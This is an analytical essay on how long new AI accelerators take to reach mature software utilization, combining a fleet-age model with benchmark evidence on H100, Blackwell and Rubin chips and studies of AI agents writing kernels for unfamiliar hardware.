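Chips do no work during installation. If installed compute triples yearly and every owner cuts installation from three months to one, running compute rises by a factor of 3^(2/12), or 1.20. Shortening the maturation lag from twelve months to three gives a slightly smaller gain, because an untuned chip still does more than half the work of a tuned one.

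### The average over a growing fleet

To find what a shorter lag is worth to a whole fleet, one has to know how old its chips are. Suppose installed peak throughput grows at a continuous rate g and owners retire nothing. Additions at any moment then equal g times the fleet of that moment. The fleet was smaller by a factor of e^(−ga) when chips of age a came into use, so their share of today's installed peak is

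g · e^(−ga)

per year of age. Such a fleet is young. If it triples each year, two thirds of its installed peak is less than a year old, and the average age is 1/g, or 11 months.

Averaging the age curve over these shares requires one integral, taken over all ages from zero to infinity:

∫ g · e^(−ga) · e^(−a/τ) da = g ÷ (g + 1/τ) = gτ ÷ (1 + gτ)

This is the average share of the gap between u₀ and ū that is still open. So

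mean utilization = ū − (ū − u₀) · gτ ÷ (1 + gτ)

With g = ln 3 = 1.10 and τ = 1 year, the fraction is 1.10 ÷ 2.10 = 0.52, and mean utilization is 0.55 − 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.419. Shorter lags give:

| Maturation lag | Mean utilization | Gain over a one-year lag | Lead over a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.419 | | |
| 6 months | 0.461 | 1.10× | 1.0 months |
| 3 months | 0.496 | 1.18× | 1.8 months |
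| 1 month | 0.529 | 1.26× | 2.5 months |
| None | 0.550 | 1.31× | 3.0 months |

A one-year lag reduces a single chip's lifetime work by 8% to 14%, but it keeps the fleet as a whole 24% below mature utilization at any moment. The fleet's loss is larger because most of its capacity is in chips that are still in their first year.

The formula is also equivalent to Nelson and Phelps's catch-up result. A fleet obtains 1 ÷ (1 + gτ) of the possible gain from tuning, which equals their Φ/(Φ + λ) when Φ = 1/τ and λ = g.

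In every row of the table, useful compute grows at g in the long run because the mix of chip ages, and therefore mean utilization, stays constant. A shorter lag raises the level of useful compute but speeds up growth only during the changeover. If the lag on all chips fell from one year to three months at the start of a year, useful compute would grow about 3.5× that year and 3.0× in each year after it.

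### Designs that arrive in steps

The calculation assumes that makers renew their designs continuously, so that every newly installed chip starts with untuned software. Real designs stay on sale for years. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's A100 first shipped in June 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and the first Blackwell chips in late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper, the H100's generation, grew from 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips in early 2023 to 77% in late 2024. Someone who installed an H100 in 2024 could use kernels that engineers had been improving since 2022.

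Removing the lag gains much less in a stepped version of the calculation, where a new design appears every two years, all buyers switch to it at once, and utilization depends on the age of the design instead of the age of the chip. With a one-year lag and yearly tripling as before, mean utilization is 0.52 just before a launch, drops to about 0.475 over the next seven months as buyers add untuned chips, and recovers by the next launch. It averages 0.493 over the cycle, so removing the lag would gain only about 11%, compared with 31% in the continuous version.

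Reality probably lies between the two. Other chipmakers don't renew their designs on Nvidia's schedule, which smooths the steps for the world as a whole. Google's TPUs, for example, shifted to more powerful chips in the middle of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number shipped by Google's partner Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters, while their total computing power doubled because of this shift. New AI models and new data centers may also need some tuning, so late buyers may not get the full benefit of earlier work. The gain of 1.31× is still better read as the upper end of the range for a one-year lag than as a central estimate.

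The assumption that owners never retire chips makes much less difference. If they scrapped every chip at the age of three, mean utilization in the continuous version would fall only from 0.419 to 0.414, because chips that old are a small part of a fleet that triples every year.

### Why faster hardware growth makes the lag cost more

If better code raises utilization by 10% at every chip age, useful compute rises by 10% however fast the fleet grows. The benefit of a shorter lag depends on fleet growth, because the growth rate g and the lag τ enter the formula only as a product. Doubling either one reduces mean utilization by the same amount.

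| Yearly growth of installed peak | Mean utilization with a one-year lag | Gain from removing the lag | Lead from removing the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.448 | 1.23× | 3.6 months |
| 2.6× | 0.428 | 1.29× | 3.2 months |
| 3× | 0.419 | 1.31× | 3.0 months |
| 9× | 0.378 | 1.45× | 2.0 months |

Ninefold growth is tripling twice, so the last row has twice the continuous growth rate of the row above it. Nelson and Phelps found the same dependence on growth in both their models, where the payoff from education rises with the rate at which theory advances and is zero in the long run if theory stops advancing. Likewise, a fleet of chips that stopped growing would eventually reach ū, whatever its lag.

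Removing the lag can gain at most ū/u₀, which is 0.55 ÷ 0.30 = 1.83×. Faster growth raises the share of brand-new chips in the fleet, which pushes mean utilization down toward u₀ but never below it. In the delay model the gain has no such limit, because chips do no work until they are installed. Removing a one-year installation delay would gain 3× for a fleet that triples yearly and 9× for one that grows ninefold.

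Faster growth raises the multiplier from removing the lag, but it shortens the lead, measured in months, from 3.0 to 2.0, because a fast-growing fleet needs less time to make up any given multiplier. At very slow growth, the lead approaches 5.5 months, the amount of mature work that a single chip loses to a one-year lag.

The bound of 1.83× also depends on launch utilization staying at 0.30 as hardware growth speeds up, which may be too optimistic. In *1974*, Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997) modeled machines that firms have to learn to run, using a learning equation that resembles Nelson and Phelps's catch-up model. They let new machines start out less productive when technology advances faster, reasoning that people are then less familiar with what they are buying. In their account, productivity growth can seem to stall when much better machines arrive, and they suggest that information technology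 had this effect after 1974.

If chips behaved that way, and launch utilization fell to 0.20 at ninefold growth, mean utilization would be 0.309 instead of 0.378. Removing the lag would then gain 1.78×, and the bound would rise to 2.75×. These values are illustrative, but engineers do have fewer old kernels to reuse when a design is radically new.

Greenwood and Yorukoglu also assume that firms can pay to learn faster. A plant that hires more skilled workers for this purpose closes more of the gap to its machines' full potential each year, though improvements become harder as the gap shrinks. A chip's maturation lag similarly depends on how much skilled effort goes into its software, and AI agents might supply some of that effort.

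A cotton mill built in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1834 added no new machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour of labor grew by an average of 2.3% a year, apparently from learning alone. In a fleet of AI chips, by contrast, new hardware keeps arriving, and the learning has to start again each time.

A lag therefore reduces the benefit of faster hardware growth. Suppose installed peak goes from tripling each year to growing ninefold, as it might in a takeoff. With a one-year lag, mean utilization eventually falls from 0.419 to 0.378, so the extra hardware brings about 10% less useful compute than it otherwise would. With a three-month lag the loss is 7%, and with no lag it is zero. Shortening the lag reduces this loss, but the ninefold growth itself has to come from the supply of chips.

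## How long recent chips took to reach mature efficiency

Those examples assume a one-year lag, and few public measurements exist to test that. The most detailed measurements of whole training runs come from Patel and Nishball, who trained GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilization rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8.

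### The H100 in its second year

It isn't entirely clear how old the H100 was at that point. Epoch AI dates the first shipments to late 2022. Patel and Nishball count January 2024 as one year after mass deployment began, but they also count April 2025 as 23 months after, which would put the start in May 2023. On either count, the chip had been in large-scale use for at least eight months when the climb in their data began.

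Efficiency seems to have leveled off by the end of 2024. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024. That alone is weak evidence, because a small model needs less traffic between chips and so gains less from better communication code. But results for two larger models also suggest a plateau. In BF16, Llama 3 70B reached 54.5% on 64 chips and Llama 3 405B reached about 54% on as many as 2,304, almost exactly the GPT-3 figure.

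All these runs used Nvidia's scripts on Nvidia's own cluster, so they show what a very good operator could achieve. Customers often achieved less. On one of Google's older H100 services, utilization was 10% below the market average for models of about 70 billion parameters and 15% to 20% below it for mixture-of-experts models.

Nvidia's specialists, meanwhile, were getting more performance from its chips than its released software did. MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. According to Fierce Network's *Software tweaks are Nvidia's secret AI sauce*, Nvidia reported 900 trillion operations per second per chip on 512 H100s in 2024, 27% more than a year before. That is about 45% of the FP8 peak in 2024, up from 36% in 2023. Patel and Nishball's public scripts were still at 29.5% utilization in January 2024. The comparison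 is rough because some layers ran at higher precision, but it suggests that ordinary users wait longer for mature software than the vendor's benchmark team does.

### The GB200 in 2025 and since

Blackwell's main product for large-scale training was the GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs with fast copper links. In August 2025, about nine months after the first Blackwell shipments, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on it. They thought its software was maturing slightly more slowly than that of earlier generations, but expected considerable improvement by the end of the year.

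Reliability was a separate problem. The copper links kept failing even after long acceptance tests, and operators complained about the tools for finding the faults. Model FLOP utilization leaves out such failures because it is measured while a run is going well. A cluster that is down a tenth of the time loses a tenth of its useful work, however good its kernels are. A GB200 also cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to match the H100's performance per dollar.

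Nvidia's June 2025 MLPerf results, from the same summer, look much better. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 121 minutes on 512 GB200 GPUs and 269 minutes on 512 Hopper GPUs. The GB200s were 2.22 times as fast, and their peak FP8 throughput was about 2.27 times Hopper's. By this measure, the GB200 ran at 98% of Hopper's utilization after shipping for about seven months, while Hopper had been shipping for two and a half years.

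The two accounts are compatible. A two-hour run hardly tests reliability, and the engineers who designed the chip are its most skilled users. Some of the utilization also came from hardware, because the GB200 connects 72 chips at high speed, while the H100 connects eight. In its largest run, on 2,496 GPUs, Nvidia used only 64 of the 72 in each rack. It recommends leaving some out of any one job, partly so that a single failure doesn't stop the whole rack. A utilization figure that covers only the chips in use leaves out the other 11%.

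Since then Blackwell has clearly become usable at scale, though the evidence comes mostly from Nvidia. In the June 2026 MLPerf round, Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a run of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, more than three times as many as the year before. Nvidia also reports in *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* that it pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, in its 4-bit NVFP4 format. Blackwell supports that format in hardware, so the pretraining was probably a long production run on Blackwell chips, which would be better evidence of reliability than a benchmark that ends in minutes.

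### Attention kernels on three chips

Attention kernels give a cleaner comparison across chip generations than whole training runs, which mix many kernels. Much the same group of programmers has written an attention kernel for each generation and reported what share of the chip's peak performance it reached.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) ran two to four times as fast as earlier code on an A100, but it reached only 25% to 40% of the chip's peak, according to *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023). The second version divided the work better among the chip's processors and reached up to 73%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reached 75% of peak on the H100, and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reached 71% on the B200. In September 2026, about 22 months after the B200 first shipped, Stashuk and colleagues beat the *FlashAttention-4*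 kernel by 13% on the forward pass of unrestricted attention.

The table uses Epoch AI's shipping dates, and every share is of the 16-bit peak:

| Chip | First shipments | Kernel | Published | Share of peak | Months after first shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | FlashAttention | June 2022 | 25–40% | 24 |
| A100 | June 2020 | FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | up to 73% | 37 |
| H100 | late 2022 | FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | up to 75% | about 20 |
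| B200 | late 2024 | FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | up to 71% | about 16 |

The A100's best kernel in this series came out after its successor had gone on sale.

Kernels written for older chips run inefficiently on new ones. Shah and colleagues found that FlashAttention-2 reached 35% of peak speed on an H100. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that it reached 401 trillion operations per second on a B200, or about 18% of the peak. That test used causal attention on fairly short texts, which lowers the figure somewhat. Still, the chips' peak speed rose about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while FlashAttention-2 became only about 1.8 times as fast.

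One reason is that chip designers speed up some parts of a chip and not others. Attention needs matrix multiplications and exponentials, which run on separate units. For a block of 256 by 128 tokens on a Blackwell B200, Zadouri and colleagues count 2,048 clock cycles for the multiplications and 2,048 for the exponentials. A Hopper chip has half the matrix speed per cycle and the same exponential speed, so the multiplications take 4,096 cycles and the exponentials still take 2,048. A kernel that did the two in turn would keep the matrix units busy 67% of the time on Hopper but only 50% on the B200. Programmers therefore had to overlap the two more tightly on Blackwell, and FlashAttention-4 also moves some of the exponentials to less busy units.

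FlashAttention-3 could not serve as a stopgap because the matrix instructions written for Hopper do not run on Blackwell. Even within one generation, code that is fast on one chip may be slow on another. In the same evaluation of CUDA Tile, a newer Nvidia programming system, one kernel ran 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the B200, but the identical code ran at about half FlashAttention-2's speed on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip for workstations.

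Some of this tuning is also short-lived. The later GB300 has exponential units that are twice as fast, and Nvidia says they speed up attention by as much as 1.3 times. Workarounds for the B200's slow exponentials therefore help less on the GB300.

### How far to trust three generations

If 70% of peak counts as mature, the time to reach maturity fell from 37 months on the A100 to about 20 on the H100 and 16 on the B200. Projecting that trend forward would be a mistake, because it disappears when the threshold is raised to 75%. At that level, the H100 still took 20 months, and the A100 never got there in this series. The B200 may have taken as long as 22 months, because FlashAttention-4 reached only 71%, and a further 13% gain over that would bring it to about 80%.

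The A100's 37 months also include the time it took to invent FlashAttention, which nobody needed to do again for the H100. Publication dates can also make the lag look too long, because code may circulate long before the paper. In a blog post also titled *FlashAttention-4*, the programmers say they first released code eight months earlier. If the post came out with the paper, that release was around July 2025, about eight months after the first shipments, though the 71% figure is for the finished version. Nvidia's engineers had meanwhile copied several of the techniques into cuDNN, whose latest version is about as fast. Customers could therefore have had fast attention on the B200 well before the paper came out.

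Converting these waits to τ, the time it takes to close 63% of the gap, requires a launch value and a plateau. FlashAttention-2's 35% on the H100 and 18% on the B200 can stand in for launch utilization. Shah and colleagues put plain matrix multiplication at 80% to 90% of the H100's peak, which offers a guide to the plateau. With a plateau of 80%, τ is about 9 months for the H100 and 8 months for the B200. With a plateau of 90%, it is about 15 months and 12 months. The assumed one-year lag falls within both ranges, and the difference between the two chips is smaller than the uncertainty about either.

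### Training gains on unchanged hardware

MLPerf results from successive rounds can show how much software alone improves a system's performance if the number format stays the same, but the format often changes. The H100's 27% gain between 2023 and 2024 came partly because Nvidia ran more of the model's layers in FP8, which raises the ceiling for those layers.

The change of format was larger with Blackwell. Nvidia reports that its GB200 systems trained Llama 3.1 405B up to 1.4 times as fast in one MLPerf round as in the previous one, but the first result used FP8 and the second used NVFP4. The speedup therefore doesn't show that GB200 utilization rose. NVFP4 has twice the peak throughput of FP8, so if every operation had moved to it, utilization would have fallen to about 70% of its old value even as output rose by 40%. Training keeps some operations at higher precision, so the actual fall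 was smaller.

A result from the cloud provider Lambda is probably closer to a pure software gain. Lambda's time to train Llama 3.1 8B on the same GB300 system fell from 14.25 minutes to 11.59 between two consecutive rounds, the second in June 2026. Lambda credits this 1.23x speedup to improvements in the software stack.

Nvidia's figures outside MLPerf are higher. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, the GB300's throughput in Nvidia's training library rose from 1,088 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip between November 2025 and June 2026. This 1.5× gain reflects higher utilization only if both runs used the same number format. The same comparison lists the GB200 at 606 trillion, which would make the GB300 2.7 times as fast, but Nvidia claimed at most 1.6 times in MLPerf that June. Either the workload differs or the GB200 figure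 comes from older software, so the 2.7× is a poor measure of the difference between the chips.

### Inference and the first Rubin results

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes an independent inference benchmark that SemiAnalysis reruns continuously on hundreds of chips with open-source software, so the results show how a chip's performance changes with its software. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) use the benchmark for a first look at Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Engineering samples of Rubin running the model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the GB200 did in July 2026, and 5 times as much per dollar. The gap was wider when Rubin was compared with the GB200 of early 2025, so the GB200's software had improved in the meantime.

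At the cloud operator CoreWeave, early GB200 inference results also improved substantially over several months as engineers tuned scheduling, networking and software. The company expects Rubin to improve similarly from a first result of ten times Blackwell's output per megawatt.

Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims an even larger gain, up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on recorded coding sessions in which AI agents work through long tasks. Pulse 2.0, a business news site, notes that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results.

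The spread from 5 to 30 probably depends more on the choice of workload and baseline than on the maturity of Rubin's software. Nvidia's comparisons of the GB300 with Hopper vary in the same way. Nvidia claims an advantage of up to 50 times per megawatt on one set of InferenceX data, but up to 15 times for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Output per megawatt also rises without better software when a chip needs less power or has faster memory.

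### Age, date and generation

Ibarra and colleagues' comparison can be made in two ways, neither of which isolates the effect of the chip itself. Comparing Rubin with the GB200 on the same day puts a new chip with untuned software against one whose software has been tuned for more than a year. Comparing them at the same age removes that handicap, but Rubin's programmers benefit from what people learned in between.

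The difficulty is general, and demographers meet it when they try to separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth. Suppose utilization depends on a chip's age, on the date and on when the design was launched:

ln u = α · age + β · date + γ · launch date

A chip's age is the date minus its launch date, so adding any number to α and γ and subtracting it from β doesn't change the predicted utilization for any chip on any day.

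If each chip's utilization grows by 20% a year and each new design starts at the same level, engineers may be learning each chip from scratch. Alternatively, general advances in software may raise utilization on all chips by 20% a year, while new designs get harder to program at the same pace and so start no higher. No amount of such data could distinguish these explanations, although their implications are quite different. FlashAttention-2's falling share of the peak makes the second explanation quite believable.

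Real data aren't perfectly smooth, which helps separate progress by date from progress by age. When several generations speed up on the same day, the cause is probably a general advance. FlashAttention-4, a kernel written for Blackwell, includes one such advance. It has processors start the longest pieces of work first, and the same change made standard attention run 4% to 8% faster on an H200, an upgraded Hopper chip. That change was progress by date, while the part of the kernel that deals with Blackwell's slow exponentials was progress by age.

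Nvidia's June 2025 results include a similar case. In unverified runs after the submission deadline, its engineers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 8% faster on the GB200 than in the official round. The H200, an older chip, was 10% faster than in the previous round, which suggests that software gains don't come only from getting to know a new chip.

The three kinds of gain leave different traces when one follows an old chip alongside a new one:

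| Kind of gain | New chip | Older chip, already tuned | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time rise | levels off higher | also rises, if the code carries over | higher for good |
| Faster maturation | climbs more steeply to the same level | no change | higher only at first |
| Higher ceiling | produces more | produces more, if it supports the change | the same or lower |

FlashAttention-3 is an example of the last row. On the H100, it reached 740 trillion operations per second in FP16, a 16-bit format with the same peak as BF16, or 75% of that peak. In FP8, which has twice the peak, its output was 1.6 times as high, at nearly 1,200 trillion, but utilization fell to about 61%. Dividing the FP8 output by the 16-bit peak would give a utilization above 100%.

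### Two readings of the H100 curve

The rise from 34% to 54% could be a one-time gain. In that case, the H100 had leveled off at about 34% with 2023 methods, and better methods then raised that level. If those methods also work on Blackwell, it should start near 54% and the jump won't happen again.

On the other reading, the plateau was near 55% all along and the software took time to reach it, as it would again with each new design. But the smooth catch-up curve fits the measurements poorly. Utilization on that curve rises fastest at the start, so a chip that gained 20 points in its second year of mass deployment must have gained at least as many in its first. The H100 would therefore have started at 14% or less, or at 21% or less if mass deployment began in May 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the 36% that Nvidia's benchmark team had apparently reached in FP8 during 2023.

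The illustrative values used so far (0.30 at launch, 0.55 when mature, a lag of one year) have the same problem. They give an efficiency of 0.46 after one year and 0.52 after two, but the benchmark shows 0.34 and 0.54. A delay followed by a quick rise would fit better. If the efficiency of the public software stayed at 0.34 until January 2024 and then rose toward 0.55, the lag τ was only about 4 months, or about 8 if the plateau was 0.60.

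The limited evidence on Blackwell is mixed. Attention kernels had to start over at about 18% of peak, as the lag reading predicts. But Nvidia's whole training run matched Hopper's utilization within about seven months of the first shipments, which suggests that much of what engineers had learned about scheduling and communication carried over with little delay. Both readings are probably partly right, and which fits better probably depends on how much of a workload's time goes to kernels that use a chip's newest features.

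SemiAnalysis could settle much of this by repeating its H100 experiment on the GB200. It would run one model, such as Llama 3 405B, in one number format on one cluster with each release of Nvidia's software since early 2025. Running every release on H100s as well would separate the effect of general software improvements over that period from the effect of time since a chip's launch. If the GB200 climbed to about 54% in BF16 while the H100 stayed where it was, that would mean the GB200's software had lagged and then caught up. If both rose together past 54%, that would mean newer software had raised the plateau.

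## Whether AI agents shorten the wait on a new chip

Human engineers did nearly all the tuning behind those measurements. AI agents might shorten the lag on future chips, because they write code quickly and a company can run hundreds of them at once. But language models learn to program from existing code, and very little of it is written for a new chip. An agent that writes good kernels for one chip may also use techniques that don't suit the next, much as FlashAttention-2 ran poorly on the B200.

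### Old instructions and new ones

*KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when the hardware changes but the task stays the same. It used central processors (CPUs) built on designs from Arm, which has extended its instruction set several times. Arm's Neon and SVE instructions work on vectors, which are short rows of numbers, and SVE2 adds more instructions of that kind. SME2 is a bigger change, with an instruction that multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another and adds the products to a two-dimensional tile stored on the chip. Fast matrix code for SME2 is therefore structured differently from fast matrix code for SVE.

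The benchmark has 99 kernels from four open-source collections. An agent starts from plain C++ loops and gets 40 tool calls, which it can use to compile a version, test and time it on the real processor, or inspect the machine code. It never sees the sizes of the test inputs. Its score is the running time of an expert's kernel divided by the running time of its own, so a score above 1 means the agent's kernel is faster.

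Fourteen combinations of language model and agent software took the SVE tests on Amazon's Graviton3 processor. The table gives the best average score for each collection and compares the kernels with the hardware limit, a version of the roofline bound:

| Collection | Best agent score | Expert's share of the limit | Best agent's share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn (computer vision) | 2.74 | 7% | 19% |
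| llama.cpp (language models) | 1.95 | 8% | 16% |
| SIMD Loops (Arm's sample loops) | 1.56 | 37% | 50% |
| KleidiAI (Arm's hand-tuned AI kernels) | 0.70 | 43% | 30% |

The agents beat ncnn by the widest margin, but even their best kernels there ran at less than a fifth of the limit on average. On KleidiAI, where Arm's engineers had come closest to the limit, no agent matched their kernels overall. The best agent was faster on two of the six kernels and slower on the other four.

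Across all 79 SVE kernels, agents tended to score higher where the expert's code had a smaller advantage over plain code (a rank correlation of −0.69). For RMSNorm, a step that rescales a model's intermediate values, the expert's code was only 1.3 times as fast as plain loops, and the median agent score was 6.0. For matrix multiplication with 4-bit weights, the experts' code was 25 to 29 times as fast as plain loops, and the agents' code reached 0.57 to 0.69 of the experts' speed.

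These gains can carry over to a running model. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 matrix kernels for two small language models on Amazon's Graviton4. The models then processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast as with llama.cpp's optimized code, and generated answers 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast, with no loss of quality. Each new kernel fits a single matrix shape, whereas llama.cpp has to support many. For Llama 3.1 8B on 16 threads, the prompt-processing speedup fell from 1.39× at 512 tokens to 1.18× at 8,192, because the agent had not rewritten attention, which takes a larger share of the time in long texts.

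Most of this gain is a one-time rise in utilization, achieved with instructions that programmers have known for years. To shorten the lag on a new chip, agents must also do well with unfamiliar instructions.

### From vectors to matrix tiles

Four models did about as well on SVE2 as on SVE. On eight sample loops that need SVE2 instructions for best performance, they scored between 0.94 and 1.05 times their SVE scores, and all four still beat the experts.

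For the step to SME2, Huang and colleagues compared five models on six KleidiAI kernels for each instruction set, with three runs per model. SME2 ran on Apple's M4, and each score is relative to the expert's kernel for that instruction set:

| Model | Score on SVE | Score on SME2 | SME2 score ÷ SVE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
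| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest SVE score of the five models but lost more than half of it on SME2, so skill with the older instructions poorly predicted skill with the new ones. The two Claude models held their position, but Sonnet started low, at about a quarter of the expert's speed, and Opus's SME2 scores varied a lot from run to run.

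Much of the difference depends on whether a model uses the new style at all. Opus used the matrix tiles in 15 of its 18 final SME2 kernels, Sonnet and GLM-5.3 in five each, and DeepSeek in one. On one BF16 matrix multiplication, Opus used the tiles and reached 0.94 of the expert's speed, while Sonnet and DeepSeek kept to vector-style code and reached 0.06 and 0.05.

Opus's first version of that kernel for the new instruction set, SME2, didn't compile, because it loaded scattered data in a way the processor doesn't allow in the mode SME2 requires. The next two versions gave wrong answers, until Opus worked out that certain masks had to match the 16-bit inputs instead of the 32-bit results. At the ninth call it had a correct kernel, which ran at 0.37 of the expert's speed. Spreading the work over all four tiles raised this to 0.80 two calls later. Opus spent most of its remaining calls rearranging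 the input data, and its best version came at call 29. KleidiAI's code is public, so Opus may have seen similar kernels in training, though its early mistakes don't look like copying.

A weaker model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored lower when it could use the new instructions. Over 20 KleidiAI kernels on the M4, it averaged 0.141 with only Neon allowed, 0.059 when it could also use the vector part of SME2, and 0.085 with all of SME2. None of its final kernels used the tiles for matrix products. In a separate test, Arm's documentation raised its score from 0.083 to 0.130, but mainly because the model used Neon for 14 of the 20 kernels instead of seven. A list of common SME2 mistakes doubled the 0.083 score to 0.167, although five kernels got slower.

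This is limited evidence about AI accelerators. The kernels ran on a single core of a CPU, and only 20 of them had an expert SME2 version for comparison. The two sets of scores also come from different machines and different expert kernels, so a ratio may partly reflect how well Arm's engineers had tuned each set.

### Weeks and hours at Meta

Meta has the problem on a larger scale, because it runs its advertising models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on its own chip, MTIA. *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes the company's response, an agent system of the same name. Meta's engineers estimate that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and optimize one kernel for one type of chip. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and invalidates much of that tuning. The engineers report that their agents have cut the work from weeks to hours.

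The wait depends as much on the number of kernels as on the time each one takes. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations just to prepare their input data. Agents can work on 200 kernels at once, while a team of ten people, at two to eight weeks per kernel, would need nine months to three years to write them for one new chip. The simplest kernels surely take less time, but at the slow end of that range the next chip would arrive before the team had finished.

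A missing kernel can also do more harm than a slow one. If MTIA has no kernel for one of the preparation steps, Meta may have to run those steps on separate CPU servers and send the results over the network. In one production model, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, when the limit was under 100. In other cases, the model cannot launch on the chip until someone writes the kernel. The wait then has the same effect as an installation delay, and in a fleet that triples yearly, each month of delay reduces useful compute by nearly 9%.

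Public code contains almost nothing about MTIA, so Meta's engineers give their system a library of documents on each chip's memory, special instructions and common errors. The system retrieves relevant pages as it works. If the compiler reports an unknown instruction, for example, the system retrieves the page that explains it. Another page explains that MTIA has a hardware table for looking up values of GELU, a common function in neural networks. Ordinary GPU code would not use such a table. Without these documents, the models wrote GPU code that failed to compile on MTIA or gave wrong results.

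The system produced correct kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on all three kinds of chip, or 480 combinations. In Meta's own applications, it reached speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch, but these figures don't show how close the kernels came to the hardware limit. The 17× speed-up came from an MTIA kernel, and generic code for a young in-house chip is probably easy to improve on. All these figures are Meta's own, and the comparison of weeks with hours is an estimate, not the result of a controlled trial.

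"Hours" may also be optimistic for difficult kernels. In *SpecGen*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) put a typical agent run at tens of hours or even days for one kernel. They found that waiting for the language model to write its next attempt took at least 70% of the time in most iterations on Nvidia's H200. They cut total time by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8 by testing draft kernels while the model was still reasoning. The wait for the model should keep shrinking as models get faster, whatever the chip.

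### TPUs and less common chips

Google's TPUs are a useful test because programmers write low-level TPU kernels in Pallas, a language far rarer in training data than Nvidia's CUDA. In *JAXBench*, Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to speed up 50 operations on a TPU v6e. The baseline was code from Google's compiler, XLA, and the model had 144 attempts at each operation.

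When the model had only error messages and timings to work from, 5.8% of its attempts were correct. Most of the others misused Pallas functions or called ones that don't exist. When Tschand and colleagues added selected documentation, the share rose to 37.3%, and the number of operations with at least one correct kernel rose from 32 to 48. The average speed-up over XLA rose much less, from 1.18× to 1.28×. Autocomp, a more structured search with the same documentation, produced correct kernels for only 45 operations but averaged 1.36×, because it spent more attempts on making correct kernels faster.

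Eight of the operations have kernels that engineers tuned by hand. The hand-tuned kernels average 2.08 times the speed of XLA, and Autocomp's average 1.60 times, counting a failed kernel as 1 because a user could fall back on XLA. Autocomp found no correct kernel for two kinds of attention that companies use to serve many customers at once. In both, the text already processed is stored in scattered blocks of memory. On the harder of the two, the hand-tuned kernel was 6.9 times as fast as XLA.

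Tschand and colleagues conclude that documentation matters more than model size. This holds for correctness, but in their smaller test of five kernels, switching to a larger model increased speed more than adding documentation did. Documentation raised Flash's average speed-up from 1.07× to 1.59×, while switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro without documentation raised it to 2.43×. Doing both raised it to 3.82×. Five kernels are too few to be sure, but better models may improve speed considerably once the code runs.

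*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) covered more makers. Agents wrote kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operations on an Nvidia A100, on chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and on two unnamed chips. They had 30 minutes per operation and wrote in Triton, a kernel language meant to work on many chips.

Some agents were much less likely to produce correct code on chips not made by Nvidia. With the model GLM-5.0, AutoKernel, an agent specialized in kernels, produced correct code for 87% of the operations on the A100 but only 25% on the Iluvatar chip. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced correct code for 83% to 96% of the operations on all six chips. On one of the unnamed chips, though, its correct kernels ran at only 0.18 times the speed of the existing ones, compared with 0.86 times on the A100. Other methods using the same model were also slow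 on that chip, which suggests that its Triton compiler is partly responsible.

Agents can't always work around such problems. On the Iluvatar chip, at least ten operations ran into missing features or unsupported number types, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. A new chip's compiler is often immature, so part of the maturation lag may depend on compiler work that kernel-writing agents don't do.

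The extra effort on unfamiliar chips was modest by human standards. Claude Code used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on them as on the A100 and took up to twice as long. At most, it needed 18 hours for all 110 operations, or about ten minutes each.

The same study shows that agents fall short of the best human code even on the A100, which has years of public examples. Zang and colleagues asked agents to replace 50 routines from cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library for matrix arithmetic. Claude Code's replacements were correct for 94% of the routines but ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's versions. That gap can't be mainly because the chip is new. The short time limit and the choice of Triton probably contributed, since the AVO agent beat Nvidia's attention kernel after a week of working in lower-level code.

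### Kernels for a chip that does not exist yet

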